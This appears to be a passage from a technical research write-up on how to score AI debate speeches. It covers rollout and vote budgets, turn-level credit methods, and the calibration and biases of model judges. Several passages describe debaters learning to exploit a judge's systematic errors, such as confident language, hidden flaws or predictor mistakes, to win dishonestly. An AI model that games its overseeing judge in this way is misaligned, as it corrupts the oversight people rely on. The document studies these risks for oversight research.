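| 1 | 8 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.18 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.040 | 0 | 0.20 |

Eight votes on one rollout remove most of the noise, but eight rollouts with one vote each are more precise than one rollout with unlimited votes. With these figures, eight votes per rollout would be best if generating a rollout took about twelve times as much compute as a vote.

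The calculation is different for the last speech of a debate. In the two-speech format of Kenton and colleagues, nothing follows the critique, so all the noise comes from the judge and only more votes can reduce it. Half of their updates train critiques, and for these the eight votes remove seven eighths of the noise.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, and they suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too stubborn. Collecting more votes would help tell these explanations apart, because it reduces noise but cannot make a stubborn judge change its assessment.

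The judge that Arnesen and colleagues use needs few repeated votes. They read its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the two debaters' names, so a second reading of the same transcript should give nearly the same number. The number still varies with the order in which the debaters appear, which they randomise. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recommend judging every transcript in both orders, because some models favour the answer in a particular position. If the preference is equally strong in both orders, averaging the two verdicts removes it.

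Khan and colleagues also pooled several people's verdicts on the same question. With up to six verdicts, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They do not settle whether the gain came from averaging out the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters' mistakes, which is the same distinction as between σ_v² and σ_c².

A trainer can measure both variances in a pilot run by sampling several rollouts for each of a few dozen speeches and collecting several votes on each transcript. The variance of the votes within a transcript estimates σ_v². The variance of the transcript averages for one speech, minus σ_v²/m for m votes per transcript, estimates σ_c². More rollouts or votes will not reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

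### How often the better speech loses

To train on siblings, what matters is the difference between two averages. If each rollout has a standard deviation of σ, including the noise from its votes, and all rollouts are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For roughly normal errors and a true gap of d, the chance of ranking the siblings wrongly is

Φ(−(d/σ)√(n/2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.2, this gives the following error rates:

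| Rollouts per speech | True gap of 0.05 | True gap of 0.10 | True gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 36% | 24% |
| 8 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 32 | 16% | 2% | Below 0.01% |

If the gap between two speeches is halved, the trainer needs four times as many rollouts for the same error rate. For a gap of 0.05, the trainer would need 87 rollouts per speech to cut the error rate to 5%. Errors are most common when the gap is small, but those errors also matter least, since preferring the worse of two speeches that differ by 0.05 lowers expected confidence by only 0.05.

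Siblings can also share some of their randomness. If their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference between their estimates is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it as much as doubling the number of rollouts. Zhang shows that this sharing leaves the expected difference unchanged as long as each branch on its own still follows the intended sampling rules, so siblings in a simultaneous debate can share the opponent's speech from the same turn.

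### Learning from labels that are often wrong

Training can use labels that are wrong 43% of the time because it does not depend on any single label. Suppose that giving a document's date typically adds 0.05 to the judge's final confidence across many questions. Among 1,000 pairs in which only one speech gives the date, with one rollout per speech, about 570 labels will favour the speech with the date. The standard deviation is about 16, so a majority for the speeches without the date would be 4.5 standard deviations from the expected result. Even with 100 pairs, the majority would favour the speeches with the date about nine times in ten.

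This works only if the model can recognise what the better speeches have in common, and if the errors are unrelated to those shared features. Random variation in the continuations produces unrelated errors. But if the judge always overrates confident language, its errors push in the same direction on every question, and a larger dataset more reliably teaches the debater to use confident language.

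The same reasoning shows how to divide rollouts among pairs. Suppose the benefit of giving a date varies between questions with a standard deviation of τ. Averaged over P pairs with n rollouts per speech, the estimate of the typical benefit has a variance of

(τ² + 2σ²/n)/P

If the total number of rollouts is fixed, the contribution from rollout noise is fixed too, and the variance is lowest with as many pairs and as few rollouts per speech as possible. But new pairs aren't free, since someone has to pay for the history and the siblings. If setting up a pair costs F and one more rollout of both siblings costs R, the best number of rollouts per speech is

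n = √(2σ²F/(τ²R))

Suppose σ = 0.2, τ = 0.1, and every speech and every verdict takes one unit of compute. In a two-turn simultaneous debate, setting up a pair of openings takes three speeches, and each further rollout of both takes four speeches and two verdicts. The formula gives two rollouts per speech. In a five-turn debate, a rollout of both openings takes 18 units, and the best number per speech is about one. For a pair in the fourth turn of that debate, the set-up takes nine speeches and a rollout of both takes only six units, which gives three or four rollouts per speech. The real optimum for that pair would be lower, because less of the debate remains and σ is smaller.

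### What a tree of rollouts is worth

The branching tree that Arnesen and colleagues use has fewer independent samples than transcripts, because the two transcripts averaged for each opening share the opponent's second speech. If the two debaters' second speeches contribute equally to the variance, averaging halves the target's contribution and leaves the opponent's unchanged. The average then has 75% of the variance of a single rollout, so the two transcripts are equivalent to about 1.33 independent rollouts.

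The loss is greater in longer trees. In a five-turn tree, sixteen transcripts follow each opening, but they contain only one version of the opponent's second speech, two of its third, four of its fourth and eight of its fifth. If all eight speeches after the first turn contribute equally to the variance, the sixteen transcripts give an estimate about as precise as 2.8 independent rollouts would. The tree needs 45 speeches and 16 verdicts after each opening, whereas three independent rollouts would need 24 speeches and three verdicts.

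The extra speeches in the tree also allow comparisons between later siblings. The alternative is to diverge at one random turn, as Kenton and colleagues do. The table compares the two designs for simultaneous debates with two siblings per comparison. Speech counts for the random-turn design are averages over the possible turns. Last-turn speeches have no continuation, so extra votes replace extra rollouts for them.

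| Turns | Design | Pairs | Speeches | Verdicts | Independent rollouts behind each opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full tree | 3 | 9 | 4 | About 1.3 |
| 2 | One random turn, one rollout per sibling | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | One random turn, four rollouts per sibling | 1 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | Full tree | 31 | 93 | 32 | About 2.8 |
| 5 | One random turn, one rollout per sibling | 1 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
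| 5 | One random turn, four rollouts per sibling | 1 | 39 | 8 | 4 |

The tree needs only three speeches per pair at either length, but its pairs all concern one question, so they carry less information than unrelated pairs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their evaluation. The results of rollouts on the same question depend mostly on how hard that question is, so treating the rollouts as independent understates the uncertainty. The tree is still a reasonable choice for two turns, but for five turns random divergence spreads the same budget over six times as many questions.

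### Spending a fixed budget

According to the formulas, it is best to add new questions first, then more siblings, then more rollouts per sibling. Some direct evidence supports putting questions first. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their questions to train a model without a critic, its accuracy on new problems was worse.

Within one question, sampling more siblings is usually better than sampling more rollouts per sibling. Subtracting the siblings' average score uses up one sibling's worth of information, so S siblings with n rollouts each provide about (S − 1)n useful rollouts for learning which features of a speech help. If eight rollouts at one history are split evenly among the siblings, eight siblings provide about seven useful rollouts, four provide six, and two provide four. But each additional sibling requires generating another speech.

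More rollouts per speech make sense when questions are limited or when the trainer needs to know the value of one particular speech. They also help when the procedure picks the speech with the highest score, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. In the best-of-n experiments with Claude Sonnet debaters, most of the benefit of having a critic came from averaging over many critiques of each solution.

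### Trading noise for bias

A score that takes less compute than rollouts can be worth using even if it is biased. Suppose its errors in estimating the gap between sibling speeches scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. When the true gap is 0.05, it ranks the siblings wrongly 31% of the time, the same error rate as eight rollouts per speech. But if its errors are consistent, the debater will learn them, whereas the noise in rollouts averages out over thousands of training pairs.

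| Source of the score | Bias | Variance | Extra cost per speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts | None, for the chosen judge and rollout policy | High, but falls with more rollouts | The remaining speeches and a verdict for each rollout |
| Judge's opinion of the unfinished debate | Misses the effect of later replies | Low | One verdict |
| Placeholder for the opponent's reply | Favours claims that fail only when answered | Low | One verdict |
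| Learned predictor of final confidence | Can be large for differences between siblings | Low | One pass through the predictor, plus its training and memory |
| Results from similar histories | Similar texts can have different values | Moderate | No further rollouts |

### Judging an unfinished debate

The simplest substitute is to ask the judge for its confidence immediately after the speech. An early debate system, from *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna et al., 2020), used an even simpler version. It trained two agents to argue over whether a statement, such as "Michael Jordan is a professional basketball player", was true. Each argument was a path through a database of linked facts. The judge, a small neural network, scored each path on its own. The agent received this score as its reward, with the sign reversed if it was arguing that the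 statement was false.

The system classified 75.1% of statements correctly on one benchmark, compared with 73.9% for the best of five other methods. On another benchmark, it matched the best method's accuracy only after the researchers gave it pre-trained representations of the facts. Rewarding arguments separately suited this task because neither agent saw the other's paths, so no argument could be a reply. The scheme offers less guidance for debates where a speech's value depends on how well it holds up against the opponent's reply.

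Khan and colleagues found that over successive rounds of ordinary debate, GPT-4-Turbo became more likely to choose the correct debater. This does not show that its early opinions were biased, because even a perfectly calibrated judge moves towards the truth on average as evidence comes in. A better test is to group debates by the judge's confidence after a speech and compare it with the average final confidence in each group. If speakers who stand at 0.70 after the speech finish at 0.60 on average, the early opinion is 0.10 too high. Every completed training debate provides one such comparison, and the only extra step is asking the judge for a verdict mid-debate.

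A bias that affects every speech equally does no harm in training on siblings, so the trainer should run the test separately for different kinds of speech, such as those with quotations and those with unsupported claims. If the judge's confidence falls more by the end of the debate after speeches with unsupported claims than after other speeches, training on the judge's early opinions will teach the debater to make such claims.

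Training the judge to look ahead might reduce this bias. Arnesen and colleagues did something similar for practical reasons when they trained their judge partly on first speeches from consultancies, labelled with the verdict a person gave after the third speech. A judge trained this way learns to predict the verdict people reach after two more speeches. But a consultancy has no opponent, so these examples contain no refutations to anticipate.

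### A placeholder for the opponent's reply

Khan and colleagues used another shortcut to choose speeches during a debate. Their debater wrote up to 32 candidate speeches for its turn, and a model with a prompt much like the judge's rated each one by the log-probability it gave to the debater's side. The opponent's speech did not exist yet because both sides spoke simultaneously, so they used a fixed line in its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

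Scoring each candidate speech against an empty opponent reply requires no further speeches and only one output token per candidate. Because every candidate faces the same empty reply, random variation in the opponent's reply cannot affect their ranking. Choosing the best of four speeches this way raised Claude 2.1's Elo rating by 79 points in real debates. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 61% of debates against the same model without selection.

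However, the levels of these scores are not realistic speech values. In one published example, two candidates have log-probabilities of −0.00015 and −0.048, or confidences of 0.9998 and 0.953. Both look almost certain to win because nobody argues against them. A speech with a hidden flaw would also score near 1, so the placeholder cannot separate it from a sound speech. The problem is most serious for openings, because in later rounds the transcript contains the opponent's real earlier speeches and lacks only its current one.

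These experiments used the placeholder to select speeches, not to train a debater. Training optimizes harder for the placeholder score, so the model could learn to write speeches that do well against an empty reply but badly against a real one. It would be safer to screen many candidate speeches with the placeholder and run rollouts only for the promising ones.

When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base instead of GPT-4-Turbo to rate and select speeches, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate. The two models rated different speeches as persuasive, and GPT-4-Base strongly favoured one position in the transcript. Replacing the judge with a cheaper model in the rollouts could cause a similar mismatch.

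### Learned predictors and VinePPO

Developers can also train a model to predict the final confidence C from an unfinished debate. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a value network or critic, but it is unrelated to the critic in a debate. They train it on past debates by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and C. This loss is smallest when the prediction equals the history value V(h), so with enough data and capacity the model would replace rollouts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, uses such a network.

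*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested how well value networks estimate the value of a partial solution to a mathematics problem. A single model writes the solution step by step, without an opponent, and a program checks the final answer. VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with rollouts. From each step, the model completes the solution K times, and the share of correct completions estimates the value at that point. The credit for a step is the change in this estimate, and the model is not trained on the completions.

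The reference values for comparing the two kinds of estimate were averages of 256 completions from each step. With a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the value network's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference in at most about 65% of cases, while VinePPO's were that close in 70–90%. The difference was larger in picking the best of five possible next steps, where the value network was close to chance for most of training and VinePPO was consistently accurate.

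The value network explained 70–90% of the variance in outcomes, so it did not look badly trained by the usual measure. But most of this variance is probably between problems, because some are easier than others. A network can predict it well by recognising hard problems, without predicting which of two next steps is better. The same could happen in debate training, where a predictor might learn which positions are easy to defend and still be useless for comparing siblings.

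Using rollouts also improved training, although each iteration took up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and a third of the time with the smaller one. The value network also uses resources, including 112 gigabytes of memory for the larger model.

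Kazemnejad and colleagues also varied the number of completions, K, for the smaller model. Training worked with K = 1 and improved with K = 3 and again with K = 9. The larger values of K shortened training overall, although each iteration was slower. The experiment kept the number of solutions per problem fixed, so it shows that extra rollouts are worth the computation when the questions are given. It did not test whether using the same computation on new questions would have achieved more, so it does not contradict the case for few rollouts per speech.

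Differences between mathematics and debate limit how far these results apply. Checking a mathematical answer takes very little computation, while each rollout of a debate needs a model or a person to judge it. Many steps in a mathematical solution also have values near 0 or 1, where the outcomes of rollouts hardly vary. With nine completions and a true value of 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. VinePPO's high accuracy must therefore come mostly from steps after which the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Debates that stay close until the end would need more rollouts for the same accuracy.

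A rollout must also restart from everything that affects the later speeches. Zhang notes that feeding a text back into a model can differ slightly from resuming the original computation, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure the resulting noise. Zhang also proves that when part of the state is hidden, text and outcomes alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Debates would have this problem if debaters kept private notes between turns and rollouts started from the public transcript alone.

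### Turn-level credit for AI agents

Research on agents that use tools over many turns has produced other ways to use fewer rollouts. None of it concerns debate, where the agent faces an opponent that adapts its answers to defeat it, unlike a web page or a code interpreter.

Some of this work tries to make learned predictors more precise and reduce the computation they need. *VETTA* (2026) trains one small network, which keeps only the early layers of the pretrained model, to predict values for both whole turns and single tokens. The method adds a correction for each token to the credit for its turn. The corrections are centred within the turn, so they only redistribute its credit. A debate version could distinguish a decisive quotation from the padding around it, which a single score per speech cannot do.

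Other methods use outcomes from existing or branched runs. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) compares actions across similar situations and gives more weight to closer matches, so an action without an exact counterpart still gets a useful comparison. Its experiments mainly use models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Matching by similarity would be riskier in a debate, because two nearly identical histories can differ in the one date that decides the question. *TreeHCA* (2026) is closer to branching rollouts. It scores each turn by how its continuations end, uses hindsight to guide which samples to explore, and corrects for the resulting selection bias.

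A trainer can also combine a predictor with rollouts by running the debate for one more exchange, then using the predictor to estimate the judge's final confidence. This shortens the rollout, but the speech still gets a real reply. It is safer still to use the predictor only as a potential and keep the real verdict as the final reward, because debaters trained directly on the predictor's output could learn to exploit its errors.

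According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers still evaluate such methods mostly by whether the agent completes its task, which does not show whether the credit for each turn was accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues test that accuracy by comparing estimates with reference values, and their test would work for debates. A trainer could take a few hundred pairs of sibling speeches, run 256 rollouts for each speech to get reference values, and count how often each substitute scores the better speech higher. If single rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the reference values would misrank about one in 400 pairs whose true values differ by 0.05.

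## Calibrating the judge and checking that its confidence is informative

More rollouts bring the average closer to the judge's expected final confidence, but this doesn't establish whether that confidence is worth training on. The judge may lack *discrimination*, the ability to tell right positions from wrong ones. Or it may have discrimination but lack *calibration*, so that its probabilities don't match how often the positions are right. Dense rewards depend on both because they average the judge's probabilities before comparing speeches.

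### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if its confidence in positions matches how often they are right. For example, a judge might see five debates, each between a right answer and a wrong one, and give one side 0.8 and the other 0.2 every time. If the side with 0.8 is right in four of the five, the judge is calibrated, because 80% of the positions it put at 0.8 are right and 20% of those it put at 0.2 are. A *reliability curve* plots the share of right positions against the judge's confidence, and for a calibrated judge it follows the diagonal.

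An overconfident judge might favour the same sides as a calibrated one but triple the log-odds, log[C/(1 − C)]. This cubes the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 64 to 1, and a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.985. The positions it gives 0.985 are still right only 80% of the time, so its reliability curve lies well below the diagonal at high confidence and above it at low confidence. A judge that gives every position 0.5 is calibrated, since half of all positions are right, but it has no discrimination.

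Four measures separate these judges. Y is 1 if a position is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- The *AUROC* measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right position gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.
- The *calibration error* is the average distance between the confidence and the observed share of right positions.
- The *Brier score* is the average of (C − Y)².
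- The *log loss* is the average of −Y log C − (1 − Y) log(1 − C), which punishes confident mistakes heavily.

| Judge | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Gives 0.985 and 0.015 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The judge that always gives 0.5 would tie with the best judge if we compared them only on calibration error. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab (2026) rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, their study of calibration in model judges. They also prove that the AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the confidences, so a judge can rank positions just as well when its probabilities are far off.

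### How overconfidence can reverse a comparison

A distortion that preserved the order of verdicts would matter less if the trainer only compared single verdicts. When the trainer averages verdicts, such a distortion can change which speech wins. Suppose speech A leads to a final confidence of 0.55 in both of its rollouts, while speech B leads to 0.90 in one and 0.25 in the other.

| | Speech A | Speech B |
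|---|---|---|
| Calibrated verdicts | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.90 and 0.25 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| The same verdicts with tripled log-odds | 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.999 and 0.04 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The overconfident judge ranks the four transcripts the same way as the calibrated one but reverses the order of the averages. Its overconfidence also changes the strength of the training signal. With the modified DPO loss and γ = 7, the calibrated scores give B a target preference of 0.54, while the distorted scores give A a target preference of 0.71.

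As overconfidence grows, every verdict approaches 0 or 1, and the average approaches the share of rollouts that the debater wins. Extreme underconfidence squeezes every verdict towards 0.5 and leaves the averages ranked by mean log-odds. Only a linear distortion, a + bC with b > 0, preserves the order of every pair of averages.

Tripling the judge's log-odds widens the gap between 0.45 and 0.55 from 0.10 to 0.29, but shrinks the gap between 0.85 and 0.95 from 0.10 to 0.005. The trainer can't correct this distortion by adjusting γ, because γ multiplies every gap by the same factor. Sampling one rollout per speech doesn't avoid the problem either, because training still averages over many pairs.

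### The judge of 2024

Arnesen and colleagues needed usable probabilities, but the standard GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked to state them. It also tended to agree with whoever was speaking. In consultancy, where a lone model defends the right answer half of the time, it sided with the consultant in 72% of cases, even before consultancy training.

They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from two earlier studies. The labels were human judges' verdicts and their confidence in them, from 50% to 100%. The fine-tuned judge learned to write out its confidence, but the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names were better calibrated. These probabilities had clustered near 0 and 1 before fine-tuning and were more spread out afterwards. Fine-tuning also made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts.

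The likely reason is that fine-tuning minimises log loss on each token. For the token that names the winner, log loss is lowest when the model's probability for a side matches how often people chose that side. For the written-out number, fine-tuning only teaches the model to imitate how people express confidence.

#### Truth or human verdicts

In all four measures, Y can stand for the truth or for a person's verdict. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, roughly 10% of which they estimate could be wrong. If people erred at random in a tenth of cases, a judge that perfectly estimated the probability of each verdict would report 0.1 + 0.8t for a position with probability t of being right. This linear distortion shrinks every gap between speeches by a fifth but never reverses a comparison.

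Errors that depend on the speeches are worse. For example, if people believe confident claims too readily, a judge that predicts people well will reward them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased, context-sensitive judgement and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision (*AI alignment is a human problem*).

A judge can rank speeches as people do and still give them different scores. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 debate speeches, on a scale from 1 to 5, with ratings from 15 people per speech. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, and the difference varied with the kind of speech. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but scored speeches written by the early language model GPT-2 almost two points below the human average.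 A judge like that would exaggerate the gap between strong and weak speeches, even though its rankings matched people's.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

A trainer can measure the judge's confidence by asking it to state a number, reading the probabilities of its answer tokens, or collecting several votes and using the share for each side. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods in 14 models. The judges had to pick the correct response from pairs in which the other contained a subtle error. To collect votes, the researchers asked each question ten times.

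No method was reliably better than the others. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 percentage points with stated numbers, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with repeated votes. For Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, the error was highest with stated numbers, at 74 points, and lowest with token probabilities, at 65. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had errors of only about 12 points with stated numbers. Arnesen and colleagues' good results with token probabilities are therefore probably due more to their fine-tuning than to the method.

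Each method also has a weakness. Stated numbers depend on the model following the requested format, and one of Afrin and Shihab's judges failed to give a readable number 21% of the time. Token probabilities suit a judge that answers immediately. If the judge reasons first, its reasoning has usually settled the verdict before it names a winner, so the final token may have a probability near 1 even when a second attempt would reach the opposite verdict.

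Repeated votes do capture this variation, because each vote has its own reasoning. But they measure how consistent the judge is, and a judge can be consistently wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation ρ between the errors of repeated votes from one model. On one benchmark, ρ was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. By a standard formula, k votes are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so eight votes are worth about 1.05 at ρ = 0.95 and 1.4 at ρ = 0.68. Extra votes still reduce the random noise in a reward, but they do little to improve the verdict's accuracy. Errors were still correlated when the votes came from models of different families.

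*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) offers an alternative for judges that reason before giving a verdict. It trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of the judge's internal activations, to minimise the Brier score. The probe gives a calibrated confidence without repeated sampling or any change to the judge. The probe needs labelled verdicts for training and access to the activations, which companies selling models through an API rarely provide.

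### Order bias

Judges can also favour a response because of where it appears. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the smallest model changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two responses swapped places, compared with 12–15% for the MiniMax models. The smallest model was also much more susceptible to harmless padding that lengthened a response. Stronger judges showed less of both biases, but none was free of them.

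Judging each transcript in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes position bias only if being first adds the same amount of probability every time. If being first instead adds 1 to the log-odds, a true probability of 0.80 becomes 0.92 in one order and 0.60 in the other, which average to 0.76. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.80.

A trainer who can collect only one verdict per transcript should at least use the same order for sibling speeches, so that most of the judge's order preference cancels when they are compared. Independent random orders can favour one sibling over the other.

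### Correcting the probabilities

A trainer can correct overconfidence without retraining the judge. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a number T, chosen to minimise log loss on a set of labelled verdicts. In the example with speeches A and B, T = 3 would undo the distortion exactly. *Platt scaling* rescales the log-odds and also adds a constant.

The trainer has to correct the judge's confidences before averaging them, because an increasing correction can't change the order of the averages. If the averages are 0.65 for A and 0.52 for B, A stays ahead. When the confidence is a share of repeated votes, a unanimous vote gives 0 or 1, and the log-odds are infinite. Adding one imaginary vote for each side keeps them finite, so eight votes out of eight become nine out of ten.

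Afrin and Shihab tested how well such corrections carry over to new tasks. Without debate, their judges stated the probability that a single answer was correct, on tasks from arithmetic to programming. The table gives results for eight small judges over 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task, with a negative change meaning an improvement.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Cases in which it made the score worse |
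|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling fitted on the old task | −0.05 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on the old task | −0.15 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.17 | 9% |

For four newer and larger judges, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the scores slightly worse on average, but refitting it on 16 new labels improved them.

Platt scaling transfers poorly to new tasks, perhaps partly because its constant term reflects how often answers were right on the task it was fitted to. Assigned-position debates don't need this constant, because exactly one side is right in each debate. Temperature scaling, which has no constant, is the natural choice there, provided the trainer has dealt with order bias first.

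Calibrating the judge requires some fresh labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabelled data cannot guarantee calibration unless one makes assumptions about how the tasks are related. Their argument uses two tasks that look identical and on which the judge gives identical confidences, but positions are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any procedure must give the same number for both, so it is off by at least 0.25 on one of them.

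### A test to run before training

Correcting the probabilities does not help a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Debate improved this ability in only three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested. The table compares their proposer-critic debates with a consultancy, in which the proposer writes and defends its answer alone. The gain is in macro-F1, a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the answer for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

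| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

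With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. The differences in the last two rows could be chance.

In the three pairings that gained, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge tested the critic's claims, for example by running a proposed counterexample. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. In the three that gained, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's.

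For the judge to gain from a debate, the critic has to be better than that particular judge at checking answers. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them. Every debater in the experiment met that condition, including the two whose judges gained nothing.

Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right answers the judge rejected. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it. A second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming tasks, so the gain did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

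These results suggest a test that takes little compute compared with a training run:

1. Collect several hundred of the proposer's answers to questions with known solutions. With 400 answers, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of two points.
2. Have the judge and the critic classify every answer separately, and see whether the critic does better.
3. Show the judge the debates about the same answers, and see whether its verdicts improve.
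4. Read a sample of the judge's explanations and count how often it checks the critic's claims.
5. Draw a reliability curve and compute the Brier score from the judge's final confidences. Macro-F1 ignores the probabilities, so a judge could pass the earlier steps and still be badly overconfident.

Elasky and colleagues recommend such an audit but call the underlying rule a hypothesis. They had only five pairings, and in each one the critic's lead and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so it is unclear whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairings were also the most capable. The comparison with a critic doesn't directly apply to assigned-position debates, because neither debater gives an independent opinion of the answer, but steps 3 and 5 still do.

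### People and models as judges

Step 3 matters because reading a debate can make a judge worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements before the debate and again after three speeches from each side.

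| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers ensured that about half of them started with a false belief, while most of the models already had the right answers and so had little room to improve. Still, a trainer would have gotten better verdicts from Gemma before these debates than after them.

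An unchanged average can also hide large errors. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. In panels of three, debate raised the accuracy of judges with true beliefs from 91% to 97% and lowered the accuracy of judges with false beliefs from 11% to 4%. Average accuracy across both groups barely changed, although debate had pushed each group further towards what it already believed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that prior beliefs matter for people too. When people judged claims about COVID-19, debate raised accuracy by 7 points overall, but its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and only 5 for sceptics.

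People's confidence after a debate was informative in the October 2026 experiments. Accuracy was 61% over all judgments and 75% among those with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so 85 was not meant as a probability, and a reward that treated ratings of 85 or more as probabilities would be at least ten points too high on average. Human ratings like these need a fitted correction before they can serve as C.

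Weighting people's votes by their confidence raised the accuracy of groups to 65%, the best result for human judges. Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, but it did not help panels of seven copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit might come from either the variety of personas or the variety of models.

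### Errors that debaters can seek out

Calibration and accuracy are averages over a set of debates, but a debater doesn't choose its arguments at random from that set. If a judge misjudges 1% of statements and a dishonest debater can choose among 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fool the judge, assuming independent errors. According to the October 2026 study, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in a theoretical paper that systematic judge errors of this kind could let a dishonest debater win. They suggest using varied juries, because a majority vote preserves any error that most jurors share.

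Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate and looks for changes to the protocol that would reduce the damage from such error. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could verify an assumed human error rate by experiment when many important questions have no known answer. The same objection applies to calibration, because a trainer can measure it only on questions with known answers and must then assume that the judge behaves similarly on others.

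### Why calibration measured before training can fail

A judge that is calibrated on one set of debates may not be calibrated on another, and training changes the debates. Suppose a judge gives 0.70 to positions that debaters defend with precise quotations and also to positions that they defend in confident language. The first kind are right 80% of the time and the second kind 60%. If the two styles are equally common, the judge is perfectly calibrated at 0.70. If training makes confident language nine times as common as precise quotation, positions at 0.70 are right only 62% of the time, although the judge has not changed.

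The consultancy experiments of Arnesen and colleagues show a sign of such a shift. Their judge had learned from transcripts by people and GPT-4-Turbo. The Llama 3 consultant was right in half of the cases, both when it had only learned to imitate earlier consultants' speeches and after it had also trained to convince the judge. The judge sided with it only 36% of the time at the first stage and about half of the time at the second. So the judge was too sceptical at first, and the consultant's further training removed this scepticism without making the judge more accurate. In a debate, an equal bias against both speakers would cancel out, but a bias against one style of argument would not.

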